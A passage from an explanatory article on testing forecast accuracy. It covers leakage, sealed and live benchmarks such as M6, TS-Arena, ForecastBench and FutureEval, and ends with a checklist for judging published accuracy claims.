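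The platform described in *TS-Arena* (2025) publishes a quarterly archive of its energy forecasts, with their inputs and outcomes. Its database also keeps earlier versions of revised figures, so researchers can check which data were available at each forecast origin. The archive makes errors and missing origins easier to find. However, it cannot reveal forecasts that were never submitted, and later models may be trained on it once it is public.

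*Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (Aitken, Tippett and colleagues, 2026) proposes disclosure rules for forecasts sent to smallholder farmers. AI has made these forecasts cheap to produce, but the governments and funders that pay for them often cannot tell good ones from bad. A farmer who plants after a false report that the rains have begun may lose the crop.

Under the proposed rules, forecasters would state which years they used for training, which they used for choosing a model, and how many models they considered. If they changed the definition of the event, such as how much rain counts as a wet day, they would report results under both definitions. They would compare their forecasts with the best free ones as well as with historical averages, because customers have little reason to buy a forecast that beats the average by 30 percent if a free one beats it by 45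 percent.

The rules also require scores for every forecast on a regular schedule. A model that predicted the last three floods may have forecast ten in total, and a test that covers only the days before real floods would miss the seven false alarms. Developers who use AI agents to build a model would also need a way to confirm that the agents had not used the test data.

Aitken and colleagues regard only years after training, or forecasts made in real time, as fully out of sample. If a model was trained on global weather up to 2020, testing it on those years in a new country does not qualify, because the training data in effect already included that country's weather. Rain gauge readings do not qualify either if the model was trained on other measurements of the same weather. Even later years are no longer fully out of sample if the developers use them to choose the model's inputs.

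Under the proposal, forecasters would publicly record forecasts in use before the outcomes are known. A company that wants to keep its forecasts private could deposit them with a third party or publish a *hash*, a short code calculated from the file. When the company later releases the forecast, anyone can recalculate the code to check that the file has not changed. The rules are still a proposal, and Aitken and colleagues do not yet have a body to certify that forecasters follow them.

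### Sealed test data

A sealed test hides the outcomes from the entrants. In four of the first five M competitions, including M4 and M5, the organisers released the earlier part of each series and withheld the end. Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2023), in *The M6 forecasting competition*, explain that they also withheld anything that would identify the series, since entrants might otherwise have looked up the withheld values.

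Organisers also have to limit the number of scored submissions. If they return a score after every attempt, a team can submit many variants and keep the luckiest, which reintroduces the bias from picking the best of many models. Withholding all scores until the contest closes prevents this within a team, but picking the winner from many teams still introduces the same bias.

Hiding the identity of a series also stops entrants from using news or knowledge of the business, which a real forecaster would use. A hidden test set works only once. The M5 data are now public, and Islam and Mohammed could not rule out that the pretrained models they tested on M5 had already been trained on its data.

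### Competitions about the future

When a competition asks for forecasts of future outcomes, the organisers do not need to keep any test data secret. The M6 competition used 50 US shares and 50 exchange-traded funds, all named in advance, and entrants could use any data they liked. Every four weeks from March 2022, for twelve rounds, teams chose a portfolio and estimated the probability that each asset would rank in each fifth of the 100 assets by return over the next four weeks. They could revise their entry until a Sunday evening deadline, and only the last version counted.

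The benchmark forecast gave every asset a 20 percent chance of landing in each fifth. Of the 163 teams that competed from the start, only 38 were more accurate over the year. Another benchmark put equal amounts into all 100 assets, and 47 teams earned a better return relative to risk, but only 11 teams beat both benchmarks.

Three teams beat the forecasting benchmark in all twelve rounds. If each round had been a coin toss, the expected number of teams doing so would have been 0.04, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The evidence of investment skill is weaker. The most consistent team beat the investment benchmark in 11 rounds. If 163 independent teams had tossed coins, there would have been about a 40 percent chance of at least one doing that well.

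Entrants also drop out of long contests. When a team did not submit, the organisers reused its previous entry. By the last round only 28 percent of entries were new, and 39 of the 163 teams had submitted just once. Many of the final scores therefore measure how well old forecasts performed in later rounds.

### Live benchmarks for time series

A live benchmark repeats such a contest indefinitely. On TS-Arena, participants receive the latest data and must submit their forecasts before the next value arrives. For one set of quarter-hourly electricity prices, the submission window runs from 2:00 to 2:14 pm, and the system rejects later forecasts, which rules out leakage.

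TS-Arena's first published results come from a backtest of 2025, not from this procedure. Its developers ran the backtest to fill the leaderboard, with each model entering on its release date. That rule keeps the outcomes out of the models' training data, but the developers already had the outcomes when they ran the test. Chronos-2 came first, narrowly ahead of TiRex, another pretrained model, but the leading models' margins of error overlapped.

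In *Impermanent*, Garza, Rosillo and colleagues (2026) forecast activity on 400 popular GitHub projects, such as the number of code changes. Pretrained models took the top four places in the results up to 12 February 2026, but those results cover very few origins because the daily and weekly forecasts began only on 4 January. Chronos-2, one of the four models, was publicly released after the first monthly origin, 1 October 2025, so its forecast for that month was probably made after that date.

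In *LiveHouse-TS*, Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that model rankings differed sharply between live tests and static benchmarks. Chronos-2 gave the best probability forecasts on all three benchmarks based on historical data, followed by TiRex and TimesFM. In live tests on ten datasets during June 2026, Moirai 2.0 and Toto came first, while Chronos-2 and TimesFM came last among the eight pretrained models. Wen and colleagues conclude that the models that lead static benchmarks cope badly with changing data.

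Their one month of live results on ten datasets is too little to overturn the static rankings. TimesFM, Chronos-2 and TiRex were still the top three when single-number forecasts were scored by root-mean-square error, so the reversal affected only the probability forecasts. It also did not last, as the lead in the next four weekly rankings of probability forecasts passed between Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM and a fourth model, TabPFN-TS. The live and static tests also used different datasets, so a difference between their results may not be due to live testing.

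### Live tests of language models

ForecastBench tests forecasts of, for example, economic figures and political developments. Some questions come from a template applied to a data series, and others come from prediction markets, where people trade on the outcome. The benchmark compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting tournaments.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. A system from Cassi AI was the most accurate and had also overtaken the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

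The human forecasts date from 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* explains that the original superforecasters and the latest models answered none of the same questions, so the comparison relies on adjusting scores for question difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing improving AI systems with a fixed human result. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute also accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

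Another weakness of market questions is that entrants receive the current market price and can repeat it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench by 11 August had beaten that price after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Parity between the two on these questions may therefore mean that both are about as good as the market.

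FutureEval, run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, avoids the frozen comparison by giving people and AI systems the same questions at the same time. In spring 2026, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*, ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the 297 questions and were compared with the ten bots that finished highest on the leaderboard. If those 99 questions counted towards the leaderboard, choosing the bots this way would have biased the comparison in the bots' favour.

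*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), posted on 1 December, gives the latest results. The professionals finished 0.26 points per question ahead of the top ten bots, which is far from significant (p = 0.935). The p-value implies a standard error of roughly 3 points, so either side could really be ahead by about 6. The professionals had led by 9 to 20 points in four tournaments from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025. In the summer tournament, four of the ten professionals each beat every bot.

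Some researchers claimed from backtests on old questions that language models could beat superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* does not accept those results as conclusive, partly because many of the researchers admit to leakage. Professional forecasters won significantly in three of the four live tournaments in 2024 and 2025.

### The price of live tests

Live results take time. A new entry appears on ForecastBench's main leaderboard after 50 days, although an early ranking based on data questions appears after about ten. Nicolaysen's test would need about 70 daily origins to detect a difference of 1 percentage point. Nicolaysen has started a daily log of timestamped forecasts that could supply them. With monthly data like the wholesaler's, the wait could last years, and by then the business and the available models would have changed.

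Adding more series to a test does not lengthen the period it covers. Every M6 team faced the markets of 2022, and the main LiveHouse-TS ranking is based on a single June. A live test also cannot include a past recession. Nicolaysen's design is a sensible compromise because it uses a long backtest to show how the methods perform in varied conditions and a short test on later data to check for a large unfair advantage.

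### Checking a published accuracy claim

1. Do the horizon, error measure and level of detail match the decision that the forecasts will support?
2. Did the researchers choose the test period, benchmarks and exclusions before they saw any results, and can they prove it?
3. How many models, settings and datasets did they try, and does the reported result allow for that search?
4. Was every input, including revised figures, available at the forecast origin?
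5. Does the test period start after the training cutoff, or preferably the release date, of every pretrained model?
6. Do the benchmarks include a naive forecast and the best free alternative, tuned as carefully as the new model?
7. How many separate origins and unusual episodes does the test cover, and do the margins of error allow for correlated outcomes?
8. Can outsiders obtain the forecasts for every origin, including the bad ones?
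9. Has anyone recorded forecasts before the outcomes existed, and was the lead over the same benchmark as large as in the backtest?
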